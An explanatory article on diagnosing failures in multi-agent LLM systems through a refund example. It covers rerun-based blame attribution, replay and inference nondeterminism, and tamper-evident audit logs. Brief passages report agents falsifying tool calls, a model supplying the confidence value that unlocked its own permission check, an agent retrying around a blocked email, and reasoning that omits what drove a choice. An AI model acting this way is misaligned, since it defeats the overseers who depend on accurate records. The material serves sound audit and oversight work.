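Instead of asking a judge what would have happened, an investigator can try it:

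1. Restore the conditions just before the suspected step, which is often the hardest part.
2. Change that step and nothing else.
3. Let the agents continue to the end, and repeat this several times.
4. Rerun the unchanged version as often, and compare the failure rates.

Suppose 18 of 20 unchanged reruns end in the wrong refund, but only 4 of 20 do when A's instruction includes the £40. The change lowers the failure rate from 90% to 20%, which is good evidence that the omission mattered. The unchanged reruns are necessary because a model may choose differently each time. If the original setup fails half the time, a single rerun after correcting an irrelevant comma has a 50% chance of succeeding, which could wrongly suggest that the comma caused the failure.

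Reruns take too much computing for everyday use, but they can produce labels for training a judge that needs less. *AgenTracer* used reruns and planted errors to label failed runs, then trained a fairly small model on them. It reports that this model beat much larger ones on Who&When by up to 18.18%. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) lists other approaches, including spectrum analysis, a debugging technique that looks for actions more common in failed runs than in successful ones. Spectrum analysis needs many runs of similar tasks, so it suits a shop with a recurring fault better than one with a single odd refund.

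### Dividing a loss between two errors

Changing one step at a time works poorly when errors combine. Suppose A leaves out the sum, and B assumes that a missing sum means the whole order. B would have passed on the £40 if A had named it, and A would have answered if B had asked, so correcting either error prevents the whole £360 loss. An investigator who tests the errors separately will therefore attribute £360 to each, or £720 in total, which is twice what the shop lost.

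The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result, avoids the double counting. The calculation starts from a version of the run with both errors corrected, then puts them back one at a time. Each error's share is the rise in loss when it is put back, averaged over every possible order.

| Order in which the errors return | Rise from A's error | Rise from B's error |
| --- | --- | --- |
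| A, then B | £0 | £360 |
| B, then A | £360 | £0 |
| Average | £180 | £180 |

The shares now add up to £360. For n agents, the general formula is:

`share of agent i = (1/n!) × sum over all n! orders of [loss(earlier agents and i) − loss(earlier agents)]`

Here "loss" means the loss when only the listed agents' errors are present.

The method also works when either error alone would have cost the shop £360. Correcting only one error then leaves the loss unchanged, so testing corrections one at a time would attribute none of it to either agent. The Shapley calculation attributes the full £360 to whichever error is put back first, and averaging over the two possible orders again assigns £180 to each agent.

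The result depends heavily on whether the investigator removes whole agents or only their errors. The £400 payment needed all five agents, because B couldn't have ordered it without C's total and D's permission, and E had to send it. If the investigator removes whole agents and puts them back one at a time, the loss appears only when the last of the five returns. Each agent is last in a fifth of the possible sequences, so each is assigned £72 of the loss, including C, which only gave a true answer. Comparing each agent with a corrected version of itself makes more sense, but then someone has to decide what the correct behaviour was.

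The number of reruns is another obstacle. Five agents have 32 combinations of present and absent errors, 20 agents have more than a million, and each combination may need several reruns. Investigators can instead average over a random sample of orders, which gives a less exact answer.

### When people disagree about the answer

Accuracy figures based on human labels depend on the labels being right. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three people labelled each of 486 failed runs. Their agreement on the decisive step was 0.91 on the kappa scale for customer-service runs, which averaged 29 steps, and 0.67 for software repairs, which averaged 120. Length may explain only part of the difference, since code is also harder to read. Before they met to settle the uncertain cases, Chen and colleagues' annotators agreed less about the step (0.64, on a similar scale) than about the agent (0.72).

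Extra care won't remove all of this disagreement. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) presents a set of runs that keeps the labels of different annotators, who may reasonably differ because they have different ideas of how the agents should have done the task. One annotator might blame A because they think A should always pass on the sum, while another might blame B because they think B should never order a payment without it. A judge that picks B would then match only the second annotator's label.

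### When the judge makes the same mistake

A language model used as a judge may share the agents' weaknesses. If an agent states a false fact and the judge shares the error, the judge has no basis for flagging that step. This is probably most likely when both run on the same model. The correct answer to the task gives the judge an independent reference, and in Chen and colleagues' tests it raised the searching judge's step accuracy from 26.1% to 30.3%. Investigators often don't have the correct answer. In the refund case, the correct amount is known only because the customer's message survived.

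Judges also miss things that people notice. *MASIF* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to label failures in 1,828 records, then had two people check 45 of them. They found 21 more failures in 11 of those records, but only five of the 21 were found by both people independently, so a single human reviewer would have missed some too. A judge that adopts an agent's point of view, as GPT-5.6 Sol tended to in the Hugging Face investigation, may also accept the agent's excuse.

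### When no agent is at fault

A judge that must name an agent will name one even when no agent caused the failure. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* set aside 12 of 100 failed runs because the agents' behaviour had not caused them to fail. A developer who sent those runs to such a judge would get 12 wrong answers that looked reliable, and might spend days rewriting instructions that worked.

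Correctly identifying the agent that caused a failure may still lead to the wrong fix, because that agent may not be at fault. Tracing the refund to A or B would not lead the shop to the shared key, because a person issued the key before the run began and no step in the record shows that decision.

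## What can a session replay reconstruct, and what can it not?

Once they know which agent was at fault, the shop's developers may still want to watch how the £400 refund came about, check that a repair works, or find out whether B would make the same choice again. People call all three "replay", but each needs a different record and supports a different conclusion.

| Procedure | What runs | What someone must have stored | What the result can show |
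| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Playback | Nothing; software displays the recorded events in order | The events, their content and their order | What the record contains, such as B reading "ten kettles, £400" before ordering £400 |
| Re-execution with recorded responses | The agents' software, with a stored reply to every model and tool call | The same, plus the code, its configuration and the request that each reply answered | Whether the software takes the same path when it gets the same replies |
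| Re-execution with fresh responses | The agents' software and the models | The full input to every model call, the model versions and settings, the order of messages, the code and configuration, and the state of the tools | How often a session that starts this way ends in the wrong refund |
| Counterfactual rerun | The same, from a chosen point and with one change | The same, plus a copy of the conditions at that point | Whether the change makes the wrong refund more or less common |

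Recorded responses are useful for testing the ordinary software around the models. Suppose a developer changes A's software so that it attaches the customer's figure to every instruction. Replaying the session with the stored replies would show whether the £40 now reaches the text sent to B's model. It wouldn't show what the model does with the figure, because B's stored reply still orders £400. B's new input also no longer matches the recorded one. Strict replay software stops at such a mismatch, so the developer can see where the new version departs from the old.

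When a replay has the model generate fresh responses, the full input to each model call matters most. It includes the agent's standing instructions, the descriptions of its tools and anything the software fetched from memory, none of which the customer sees in the conversation.

An investigator may prefer to combine fresh model responses with recorded tool results, so that B gets the original details of order 881. This works only while the agents make the same calls as before. If B asks for the price of one kettle and didn't do so in the original run, the record won't contain the result, and someone has to run the lookup again, make up a reply or stop the run. Such new calls are more likely in runs where B behaves better than it did originally.

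### Playback for developers and reviewers

The agent software Agentao replays a session by playing back its append-only timeline. It also saves snapshots of the records' structure so that later releases can still read old files. Jin and colleagues intend the timeline for debugging, auditing, and tests that check whether a new release still produces the right kinds of events in the right order.

In one of their examples, a support agent drafts replies to customers, and a rule lets it send a reply only if the tool call has a confidence value of at least 0.9. Playback would show the value, the permission decision and the sending of the message. A reviewer could then notice that the model itself had supplied the value that allowed the message out. Jin and colleagues present three such cases as illustrations and report no measurements, so the paper doesn't show how much Agentao slows an agent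 down or how accurately it enforces permissions.

A timeline suits a reader who starts at the beginning, but a reviewer often starts at the end, with a claim such as "all tests pass", and wants to know what supports it. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, describe software that arranges the record for this purpose. It works alongside an agent and builds a graph in layers:

1. It copies the agent's transcript and parses it into records by fixed rules, keeping a link from each record to its source.
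2. A language model groups the records into units of evidence, such as a command with its output. Files, tables and plots become units of their own.
3. The model groups these units into phases of work, such as inspecting, executing, validating and claiming.
4. It adds labelled links, including "uses", "produces", "informs", "checked by" and "supports".

In the refund example, a reviewer could start from A's closing message, "we have refunded £400", and follow a "supports" link in the graph to the payment. If the model labelled the links well, B's order to pay £400 would have an "informs" link from C's total but no "supports" link from anything. The missing link would direct the reviewer to the unsupported order. The graph can't replace the timeline because, as Wang and colleagues note in their survey, runs that took different paths can have the same pattern of support.

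Kim and colleagues tried the software on two sessions of a coding agent. In one, the agent added a function to NetworkX, a code library. It checked how similar functions treat missing inputs only after the new function had passed its tests, and then added a safeguard and another test. In its final message, the agent reported one passing run, while the graph showed which test covered which behaviour. In the other session, the agent analysed air-quality data, and the graph connected a failed script to its repair and to the final tables and plot.

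These demonstrations did not measure whether reviewers worked faster or found more errors. Kim and colleagues warn that everything above the first layer is the model's interpretation, which may be incomplete, unstable or wrong. They suggest building the graph several times from the same session to see whether it comes out the same. Each example followed a single agent, so it is unclear how readable the graph would be for a session with dozens of agents.

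### Why fresh runs diverge

#### Random choice of words

Software turns a model's scores for the possible next tokens into probabilities and draws one token at random. If token i has score z_i, its probability is

`p_i = exp(z_i / T) / [sum of exp(z_j / T) over all tokens j]`

T is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. Suppose B's model is about to write a sum and is choosing between two tokens, "400" with a score of 3 and "40" with a score of 2. It picks "400" 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the token with the highest score.

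A developer who wants to keep some randomness can store the seed, the starting number from which the software generates its random draws, and reuse it to get the same draws. But *The Token Not Taken* (2026), a paper on randomness in agents, points out that a seed controls only how tokens are drawn. The model's scores for possible tokens can also change between runs.

#### Arithmetic that depends on other users

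Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can affect the total. If a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4, 4 and 4 from left to right, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000 three times and ends with 1,000. If it adds the first pair and the last pair separately, it gets 1,000 and 8, and rounds their sum, 1,008, up to 1,010.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, argues that the hardware rarely causes such differences. Many engineers had blamed graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most language models, because they do thousands of additions in parallel and the order in which these finish could vary. But repeating one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result every time.

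The main cause it identifies is the batch size, which is the number of requests a server processes together. Servers combine requests from many users to save time, and their arithmetic routines split up the additions differently for different batch sizes. The scores for B's next token can therefore depend slightly on how busy the server is, although no user's text leaks into another's answer.

The company tested this by asking an open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, each 1,000 tokens long, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After a difference like this, the answers can diverge further, because each new token becomes part of the input for the next.

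The fix is to make the routines add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these "batch-invariant" routines, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the server ran more slowly. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the normal routines, 55 seconds with a first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved one.

#### Progress since the experiment

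Two widely used programs for running models, vLLM and SGLang, now offer modes based on this idea. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported that the extra time had fallen to 34.35%, from 61.5% in the original work. But *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request for repeatable output could force the whole batch onto the slow routines, which reduced the server's output by 56%. It suggests that such slowdowns may explain why people use deterministic modes mostly for debugging and verification. Investigators care about those uses, but the original session will usually have run in the fast mode, and nobody can repeat its exact arithmetic without knowing the batches.

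Faster methods might persuade more companies to leave a deterministic mode on. The software in *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the fast routines but processes each prompt alone, then pads the batch with dummy entries to keep it the same size while the model writes. In one test, a single writing step took 19.4 milliseconds normally, 88.4 with batch-invariant routines and 32.6 with padding. The method guarantees the same output regardless of other users' requests and the order in which they arrive, but not after a change of hardware, software version or number format.

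The existing modes also cover less than their names suggest. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) define inference as deterministic only if the same prompt and the same starting state of the random sampler give identical scores, bit for bit, at every position, however the server schedules the work. They tested two small models under four kinds of change, and the table shows how many pairs of scores matched exactly with one common attention routine.

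| What differed between the two runs | Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's mode | Gemma 3 4B, vLLM's mode | Gemma 3 4B, SGLang's mode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Size and order of the batch | 296 of 296 | 193 of 296 | 206 of 296 |
| How the server cut up a long prompt | 90 of 90 | 0 of 90 | 70 of 90 |
| Whether the model wrote the text or read it back as input | 384 of 384 | 5 of 384 | 5 of 384 |
| Whether the server reused earlier calculations | 14 of 14 | 11 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

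The third row matters for counterfactual reruns because a rerun from the middle gives the model B's messages as input, whereas B wrote them token by token in the original session. With Gemma, this difference alone changed the scores almost every time. A small change in scores usually leaves the chosen token the same, but it can change a close decision, such as the one between "Queens" and "New York City".

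Qin and colleagues' system, Vosti, produced matching results in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. It generated text faster than vLLM's deterministic mode but slower than the ordinary modes. Qin and colleagues also proved that its scheduling and selected routines keep the results the same, though the proof assumes that some components, such as the compiler, work correctly. For text-to-image models, however, *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) reports no known evaluation of a comparable remedy.

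All of these methods require control over the server. A company that rents a model from a provider can't install them, and may not know which hardware handled its request. The hardware can also affect a replay. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that the number and version of the GPUs can change a model's responses considerably, especially in models that reason at length.

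#### Changes outside the arithmetic

A company may withdraw a model or replace it with another under the same name. Recording the exact version lets an investigator check whether the original model is still available. If it isn't, the investigator can only play back the session or re-execute it with the recorded responses. Investigators may also lack access to a model that still exists. The Hugging Face investigators, for example, couldn't run the internal model behind most of the agents.

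Parallel agents may also finish in a different order in a rerun. In the refund example, D's "refund allowed" reached B before C's total. If C answers first in the rerun, B's model gets a different input, with the same two messages in the opposite order. Five parallel answers can arrive in 120 orders. Replay software can prevent this variation by holding each message until its recorded turn, but only if the record includes the order in which B received the messages, not just the order in which the other agents sent them.

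Conditions also change after a session. The shop may have rewritten its policy, and a web page that an agent read may have disappeared. The date can matter too, because many agents' standing instructions include it. To recreate the original conditions, an investigator has to restore copies of the databases and files, or supply the stored results.

### How small differences add up

Suppose a session has 60 model calls, and each repeats exactly with a probability of 0.99 as long as everything before it did. The chance that the whole session repeats is

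`0.99^60 ≈ 0.547`

or about 55%. With 200 calls it falls to 13%. To repeat a 60-call session 94% of the time, each call would need a probability of 0.999.

The 0.99 is an assumption, and long outputs can match far less often. In the Feynman experiment, two randomly chosen answers had under an 8% chance of matching, because the most common answer made up just 7.8% of the total. But all the answers had the same first 102 tokens, and B's instruction, "refund £400 for order 881", is much shorter than that. An agent that writes pages of reasoning before a short instruction has many more chances to diverge.

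Exact repetition is also a stricter test than most investigators need. In many of the 45% of sessions that diverge, B might word a message differently and still order the £400 refund. Ten differently worded runs that all end in a £400 refund give the shop better evidence of a fault than one exact copy of the original, because a single copy can't show how common the outcome is.

### Payments and emails in a rerun

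Anyone who re-executes a session has to replace the tools that pay, send, publish or delete with simulated ones that return a plausible result and do nothing else. Otherwise, twenty reruns with a working payment key could send the customer another £8,000.

The first difficulty is finding all of those tools. Agentao marks tools that only read, and replay software could let those run while simulating everything else. But Jin and colleagues caution that tool descriptions may be incomplete, out of date or deliberately misleading. Even a web search sends its query to another company, and the query could contain a customer's name. It is safer to cut the rerun off from the network and then allow particular connections. It also helps if the developers put preparation and action in separate tools. In the support example, one tool drafts a reply and another sends it, so a rerun can use the real drafting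 tool and simulate only the sending.

Simulation can mislead an investigator by showing false dangers or hiding real ones. The simplest simulated payment tool always reports success, so a rerun could end with two refunds on the same order even if the real system would have refused the second. Conversely, if the real system sometimes responds so slowly that B sends its instruction again, a simulated tool that answers at once will hide the resulting double refund.

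A simulated tool also needs to keep track of earlier actions in the replay. After a simulated refund of £400, a lookup of order 881 should show the refund. If it still shows an unpaid claim, B may reasonably request the payment again, and the investigator would be studying a fault in the simulation.

Some researchers use a language model to simulate the tools instead of writing a separate simulation of each one. ToolEmu, an example given by Nian and colleagues, does this for 36 sets of high-risk tools. The model can respond to requests that the agents never made in the original session, such as a request for the price of a kettle, but it may invent the price.

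The agents may also behave differently if a detail in a simulated tool's reply, such as an obviously made-up receipt number, suggests a test. Because E belongs to another company, the shop has to simulate the whole agent rather than just its tools, so no rerun on the shop's own machines can show whether the real E would have questioned the £400.

### What exact playback leaves unknown

Even a flawless recording of everything the shop's software was set up to record may miss some of what happened. If an agent runs a script, the recorder may save the command that started the script but not the files it changed. LEDGER's software receives notices of an agent's actions as they happen, but Kim and colleagues warn that these notices may miss some kinds of tool use. They therefore treat the agent's transcript as the main source and keep a list of the transcript entries that their software didn't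 recognise. Phone approvals and conversations between staff never enter such a transcript.

Playback can also give a false impression of what information an agent had. When a conversation grows too long for a model, the software may summarize or drop the older part. Suppose B had handled a long series of questions before it ordered the payment, and by then its software had cut "one damaged kettle" from the input. A reviewer reading the full conversation would see those words near the top and conclude that B had ignored them, but B's model didn't have them when it chose the sum. Tool results can mislead in the same way. Agentao, for example, reformats and redacts them before they reach the model. To avoid this mistake, a developer has to store the exact input to every model call, or the rules and versions needed to rebuild it.

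Playback also cannot show what B would have done if A had passed on the £40. That requires repeated counterfactual reruns, which researchers use to test what caused a failure.

#### Does written reasoning explain the choice?

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. If B's transcript includes "no sum given, so refund the total", that sentence may not be the reason B refunded £400.

Two papers that Kim and colleagues cite give grounds for caution. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions for models trained to reason at length.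 When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39%.

These models are old, and the percentages may not hold for current ones. The questions were also short, so a model could use the hint without writing about it. In a long task that a model can't do without intermediate notes, it uses those notes to reach the answer, so they probably reflect more of what influenced it. Still, the experiments show that a coherent explanation can leave out what changed the result.

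Written reasoning is therefore better evidence for some conclusions than for others. If B's reasoning mentions £40 before any other agent has told B the figure, B must have got it from somewhere, and an investigator can look for the source. If the reasoning doesn't mention the kettle, B may still have read about it and been influenced by it. If B gives a reason for choosing £400, an investigator can test it by changing the circumstance B named and running the step again many times. For example, if B writes that it chose the total because nobody gave a sum, supplying the sum ought to change the order.

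The record often lacks the agent's full reasoning. The coding agent's transcripts that LEDGER reads contain only summaries of it, and only in some cases. A summary may leave out a hesitation or a discarded alternative that would have been more useful to the investigator than the conclusion.

### A checklist for the record

*Auditable Agents* (Nian et al.) lists five properties that a record needs before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict. An organization can use them as a checklist to judge whether its record would hold up in a dispute.

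| Property | Question for the auditor | How to measure it | In the refund case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The share of relevant actions in the record, and the share of needed details that survive for each | The payment system's log has the sum but not the agent behind it |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The share of phases, such as retries and approvals, that the record includes | If E refused a first attempt, the log should show that |
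| Policy checkability | Did the action follow the rules? | The share of rules that the record can settle, and the delay before a violation comes to light | The log has no field for a manager's approval |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The share of actions with a full chain back to the person who began the task, and the average length recovered | E's log has only the shared key |
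| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | A scale from no protection against changes to digital signatures, and the time needed to check | The answer depends on who can edit the logs |

An example from Nian and colleagues illustrates the difference between the first two properties. They imagine an agent that reads customer records and then sends an email. The log records both actions in full, but leaves out that a rule had blocked an earlier version of the email, that the agent had changed the text and tried again, and that a person had approved the second version. Without those events, an auditor can't tell a routine email from an attempt to get around the rule. If the log shows no retry, the auditor also can't tell whether none took place or the software doesn't record retries. Nian and colleagues suggest marking the start and end of each phase, but leave the full solution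 open.

The five properties depend on one another. If someone can alter the record unnoticed, good scores on the other four mean little. An auditor can check rules only if the record includes the relevant actions and phases. Nian and colleagues argue that an auditor needs all five properties, but they don't formally prove that five are enough. They also don't say what score is good enough for a given use, and they haven't audited a single system from start to finish.

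The extra recording need not slow agents down much. Aegis, the tool-call checker, added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per call while saving each call's arguments, output, time and permission decision, whereas a model usually takes between one and 30 seconds to respond. The researchers tested their own software with 1,000 calls in a row, so a busy system might see different delays.

#### When one missing field makes a rule uncheckable

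Policy checkability has an unusual feature. An auditor who compares a rule with a record can reach three results: the action complied, it violated the rule, or the record can't settle the matter. Nian and colleagues write the last result as ⊥ and call it "undecidable". Their Proposition 1 gives a condition under which it is certain:

`if a rule needs field f, and no relevant step in the record has f, the result is ⊥`

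The shop's rule that a manager must approve refunds above £100 meets this condition, because the log has no field for approvals.

Suppose a manager approved the £400 by phone a minute before the payment, so the shop complied with its rule. The log would be exactly the same if no manager had known about the payment and the shop had broken the rule. Any program or careful person checking the log must therefore give the same answer in both cases, and answering either "complied" or "broke the rule" would be wrong in one of them. The only sound conclusion is that the log doesn't contain enough information to determine whether the shop complied.

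Even if the shop logged every message, lookup and payment for a year, the two histories would still look alike. An approval field would distinguish them if staff had to fill it in every time. An explicit "no approval" next to the £400 would show a violation, whereas a blank could mean that someone forgot.

Nian and colleagues say the result isn't deep, and it has limits. The shop can still clear every refund of £100 or less, because the amount alone is enough to decide those. An auditor may also find the approval outside the log, for instance in the manager's phone records. The proposition applies to rules that a program can check against specific fields, but not to a rule like "don't reveal anything that could identify the customer", which requires judgement about the text.

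Replay can't show whether a manager approved the refund. Playback shows the same log, which has no record of an approval. Re-execution produces a new session, in which a manager may or may not approve a new refund, and the result doesn't show whether anyone picked up the phone the first time. If the shop adds the field now, it can check later refunds, but it can't settle the £400 one without other evidence.

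## How can anyone tell that the record is complete and unaltered?

Suppose the shop adds the approval field, and next month its log shows that a manager approved a £400 refund at 10:14. E's company or a court may still doubt the entry. The record could fail in four ways, and no single safeguard covers all four.

| Property | How the refund record could fail | What helps most |
| --- | --- | --- |
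| The entry was true when written | A bug makes B's software record an order for £40 when B ordered £400 | A recorder outside the agent, and another party's log |
| Nobody has changed it since | Someone edits the £400 a week later | A hash chain and signatures |
| No entry is missing | A payment goes through a route that the recorder doesn't cover | Numbered messages, and the log of the service that acted |
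| All readers see the same record | The shop's auditor and E's company receive different versions | A commitment published outside the shop |

### A chain of three entries

A hash function turns any text into a short, fixed-length fingerprint. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 64 hexadecimal digits, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint. In a hash chain, every entry also contains the fingerprint of the entry before it.

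A toy version shows how this works. It uses only the amount in each entry and starts from a previous fingerprint of 0:

`fingerprint = remainder of (7 × previous fingerprint + amount) / 97`

| Entry | Original amount | Original fingerprint | Amount after a change to entry 2 | Recalculated fingerprint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. The customer asks A for a refund | £40 | 40 | £40 | 40 |
| 2. B tells E to pay | £400 | 1 | £40 | 29 |
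| 3. The payment system pays | £400 | 19 | £400 | 21 |

Entry 3 contains the number 1, which was entry 2's fingerprint when the software wrote the log. An auditor who recalculates that fingerprint after the change gets 29 and knows that something is wrong. A real hash covers the whole entry, including the names and times, so changing a single letter also produces a mismatch.

To rely on the chain, an auditor needs a copy of a later fingerprint, because anyone who controls the whole file can change an entry and recalculate every fingerprint after it. The chain will then be consistent again, but it will end in 21 instead of 19. If the shop had sent the 19 to E's company that evening, the two companies could see the difference. The last entry, here the payment, is also vulnerable because no later entry contains its fingerprint.

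Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested a hash chain on a log of 10,000 synthetic events by editing and deleting events at ten positions. The chain revealed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions, missing only those at the final event. They then grouped the events into batches of 100 and built a Merkle tree for each batch by hashing the events' fingerprints in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until a single fingerprint, the root, remained. Saving the root when a batch closes also protects the batch's last event, and with this addition the system caught every edit and deletion. The tree also lets someone prove that an event belongs to a batch of 100 by supplying about seven other fingerprints, without showing the other 99 events.

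### What signatures, receipts and attestation prove

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps one private and publishes the other, which anyone can use to check the signature. A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed that exact text. An outsider can't edit the shop's signed log without invalidating the signature, but the shop can sign a new version at any time.

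A transparency log limits that freedom. It is a list, usually run by another organization, where people can add entries but nobody should be able to remove them. The log issues a receipt for every entry, which proves that the entry existed with that content when the log accepted it. Certificate Transparency, a public record of the certificates that identify websites, works this way. According to *Right to History* (2026), earlier researchers showed that a log of 80 million events needs a proof of only 3 kilobytes. These logs can also produce consistency proofs, which show that a newer version of the list still contains the older one unchanged.

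Consistency matters when two readers may hold different versions of the record. Bindschaedler and colleagues created ten pairs of logs that shared a beginning and then diverged. Each log was valid by itself, so checking its hash chain and Merkle tree revealed no problem. Comparing the Merkle roots with ones published earlier revealed the divergence in all ten pairs. Nian and colleagues propose a scale of evidence integrity that ends with signatures, so a record could reach the top level and still fail this comparison.

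Remote attestation checks the program that wrote the record. A protected part of the computer measures the running software and signs the measurement, and a verifier compares it with the expected value. A match proves that the expected program was running. Kühlewind and Birkholz describe attestation as a way to check whether a record is authentic, and a transparency log as a way to check whether it existed as claimed. They also suggest recording when attestation evidence is unavailable, since its absence may matter to an auditor.

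None of these methods ensures that an entry was accurate when it was recorded. If a bug causes B's recorder to write down the permitted £40 instead of the £400 that B ordered, the signature will still be valid, the chain intact and the receipt genuine. Attestation will confirm that the expected program, including its bug, was running. Likewise, signing the transcripts from the Hugging Face incident would have preserved both the genuine tool calls and the ones that agents had falsified.

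A hash chain can't reveal an event that never reached the recorder either. If E makes a payment through a script that the recorder doesn't cover, the next recorded event links to the previous recorded one. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. Their chained roots reveal a missing batch, but not an event that was never added to one. For future work, they suggest attesting the gateway through which all tool calls should pass, so that an outsider could check that nobody had disabled the recording. Attestation would make the recorder harder to bypass, though a stolen attestation key or a route outside the gateway would still be a risk.

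### Why the recorder should be separate from the agent

A model may misreport what it read or did, so what B's model writes about its own work is weak evidence. The surrounding software should record each event as it happens and store the entry where the agent cannot edit it. For a payment, the best entry records the request as the payment system received it, rather than as B or E described it.

Separating the recorder from the agent protects the record from the agent, but not from the company that runs both. Kühlewind and Birkholz argue that an agent's own records can be useful to its developers but can't alone give an outsider proof that nobody can later deny, so they prefer an independent store.

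The September version of their design adds another option, in which each agent's operator runs a store and the agents exchange records over the connection they already use. In the refund case, B's software would send E's store a copy of its record of the instruction. This needs no third company, and the shop could no longer change its own copy without contradicting E's. But the operators running the stores could be parties to a dispute, so an auditor has to trust them more than if an outside company kept the records.

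### Comparing the agent's log with the service's log

The best check for missing entries is usually a second log, written by someone with no reason to leave out the same events. For example, E's software could number every request it sends to the payment system, and both sides could record the number.

| Request | E's log | Payment system's log |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 41 | £25, order 879 | £25, order 879 |
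| 42 | £400, order 881 | £400, order 881 |
| 43 | No entry | £60, order 884 |
| 44 | £15, order 886 | No entry |
| 45 | No entry | No entry |
| 46 | £30, order 890 | £30, order 890 |

Request 43 took effect but is missing from E's log. E's recorder may have failed, or another program may have used E's key. Request 44 is in E's log but missing from the payment system's. It may have been lost on the way, or the payment system may have failed to log it, so the auditor should check whether the customer received £15.

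Neither log has an entry for request 45, so the gap in the numbering is the only sign of it. Without the numbers, the two logs would match and nothing would appear to be missing between requests 44 and 46. The gap doesn't show what request 45 was or whether it was ever sent, since E's software may have crashed after assigning the number and before sending anything.

Comparing totals would reveal less. E's log adds up to £470 and the payment system's to £515. The £45 difference matches no single payment because E's log is missing £60 and includes an extra £15.

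Each pair of parties needs its own number sequence, or the payment system would detect a gap every time E messaged someone else. The software should assign the number before it acts. If request 47 was the last of the day, its absence would leave no gap, so E should also regularly report the highest number it has used. Payments that arrive without a number need a separate search, since they may come from a program the recorder doesn't cover.

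The £400 refund passes this check because both logs list it with the same number and amount. The record of the payment is therefore probably complete and accurate, but the check doesn't establish whether anyone should have made the payment.

### What Aegis records and what it misses

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a tool-call checker that combines several of these safeguards. A small library intercepts each tool call a model proposes and sends it to a gateway, which allows it, blocks it or holds it for human review. The software signs every record with the agent's key and links the records in a SHA-256 chain. It records the gateway's decision and details of any human review, so the log includes blocked calls.

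Its median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per call covers extracting the arguments, the trip to the gateway and back, the risk scan and the policy check, so it doesn't show how long signing alone takes. In the same test, 99% of calls had a delay of at most 23.1 milliseconds.

The paper also reports that the risk scanner wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls, a false positive rate of 1.2%. All six were legitimate database queries with an "or" condition that resembled a known attack. This rate does not measure how often the log is wrong. Yuan and colleagues report no test in which they altered the log, so the evidence that the chain would expose a change comes from its design.

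Aegis can't record a call that bypasses its library. Its records also lack the delegation chain, and signing them doesn't add it. If E's company had used Aegis, the signed entry would show that E paid £400 but wouldn't connect the payment to B, A or the customer.

### Recording what happens between tool calls

A perfect log of tool calls would also miss the moment when A dropped the £40, because A was writing a message rather than calling a tool. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) proposes recording every time the software around a model moves information from one place to another, and identifies eight such transfers.

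| Transfer | What moves | Examples of what the record holds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observation | Tool output, a web page or a screenshot enters the model's input | Source, trust label and hash of the content |
| Context assembly | Standing rules, tool descriptions and recalled memories enter the input | Hashes of the rules and memories |
| Compaction | A summary or placeholder replaces older conversation | Which identifiers and user limits survived |
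| Memory write | The agent saves something for later | Writer, source and result of any check |
| Consolidation | Software merges saved memories | Original sources, and entries replaced or revoked |
| Action | A tool call affects the outside world | Arguments, approval, and how often the approval has been used |
| Rollback | Software restores an earlier state | Identifiers of the restored copies, and effects that already took place |
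| Delegation | A task passes to a sub-agent | The task, its inputs, the permissions passed on and the result |

A log of tool calls alone is incomplete because it would not record what an agent loses in compaction, when software summarizes its earlier context. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which summarizing software kept on average only 17% of the limits that users had set.

All eight transfers use the same record format, with six groups of fields:

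- the type of transfer, step, session, time and previous record's hash
- the component that acted, the person or organization responsible, and the permission in force
- the identifiers, hashes and labels of everything that went in
- the same details for everything that came out
- the checks that the software ran, their results, and any user limits still in force
- for actions and rollbacks, the identifiers of the saved copies and of the model server's stored calculations

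If A's software had marked the £40 as a user limit, the record of its handoff to B could have listed the limit beside the task, showing that the task left it out. But someone or something has to recognize the limit first. Simple matching can check whether an order number is still there after a rewrite, but checking whether a reworded summary still includes the customer's wishes requires another model, which can also make mistakes.

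Shah and Kathrotia built a test version and ran it on 240 sequences of steps. Half were sound, and each of the others contained one of six kinds of planted fault, such as an approval reused after a rollback.

| Record | Faulty runs caught | False alarms on sound runs | Faulty step identified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spans that follow OpenTelemetry's conventions | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
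| Transfer records, with checks that need no model | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
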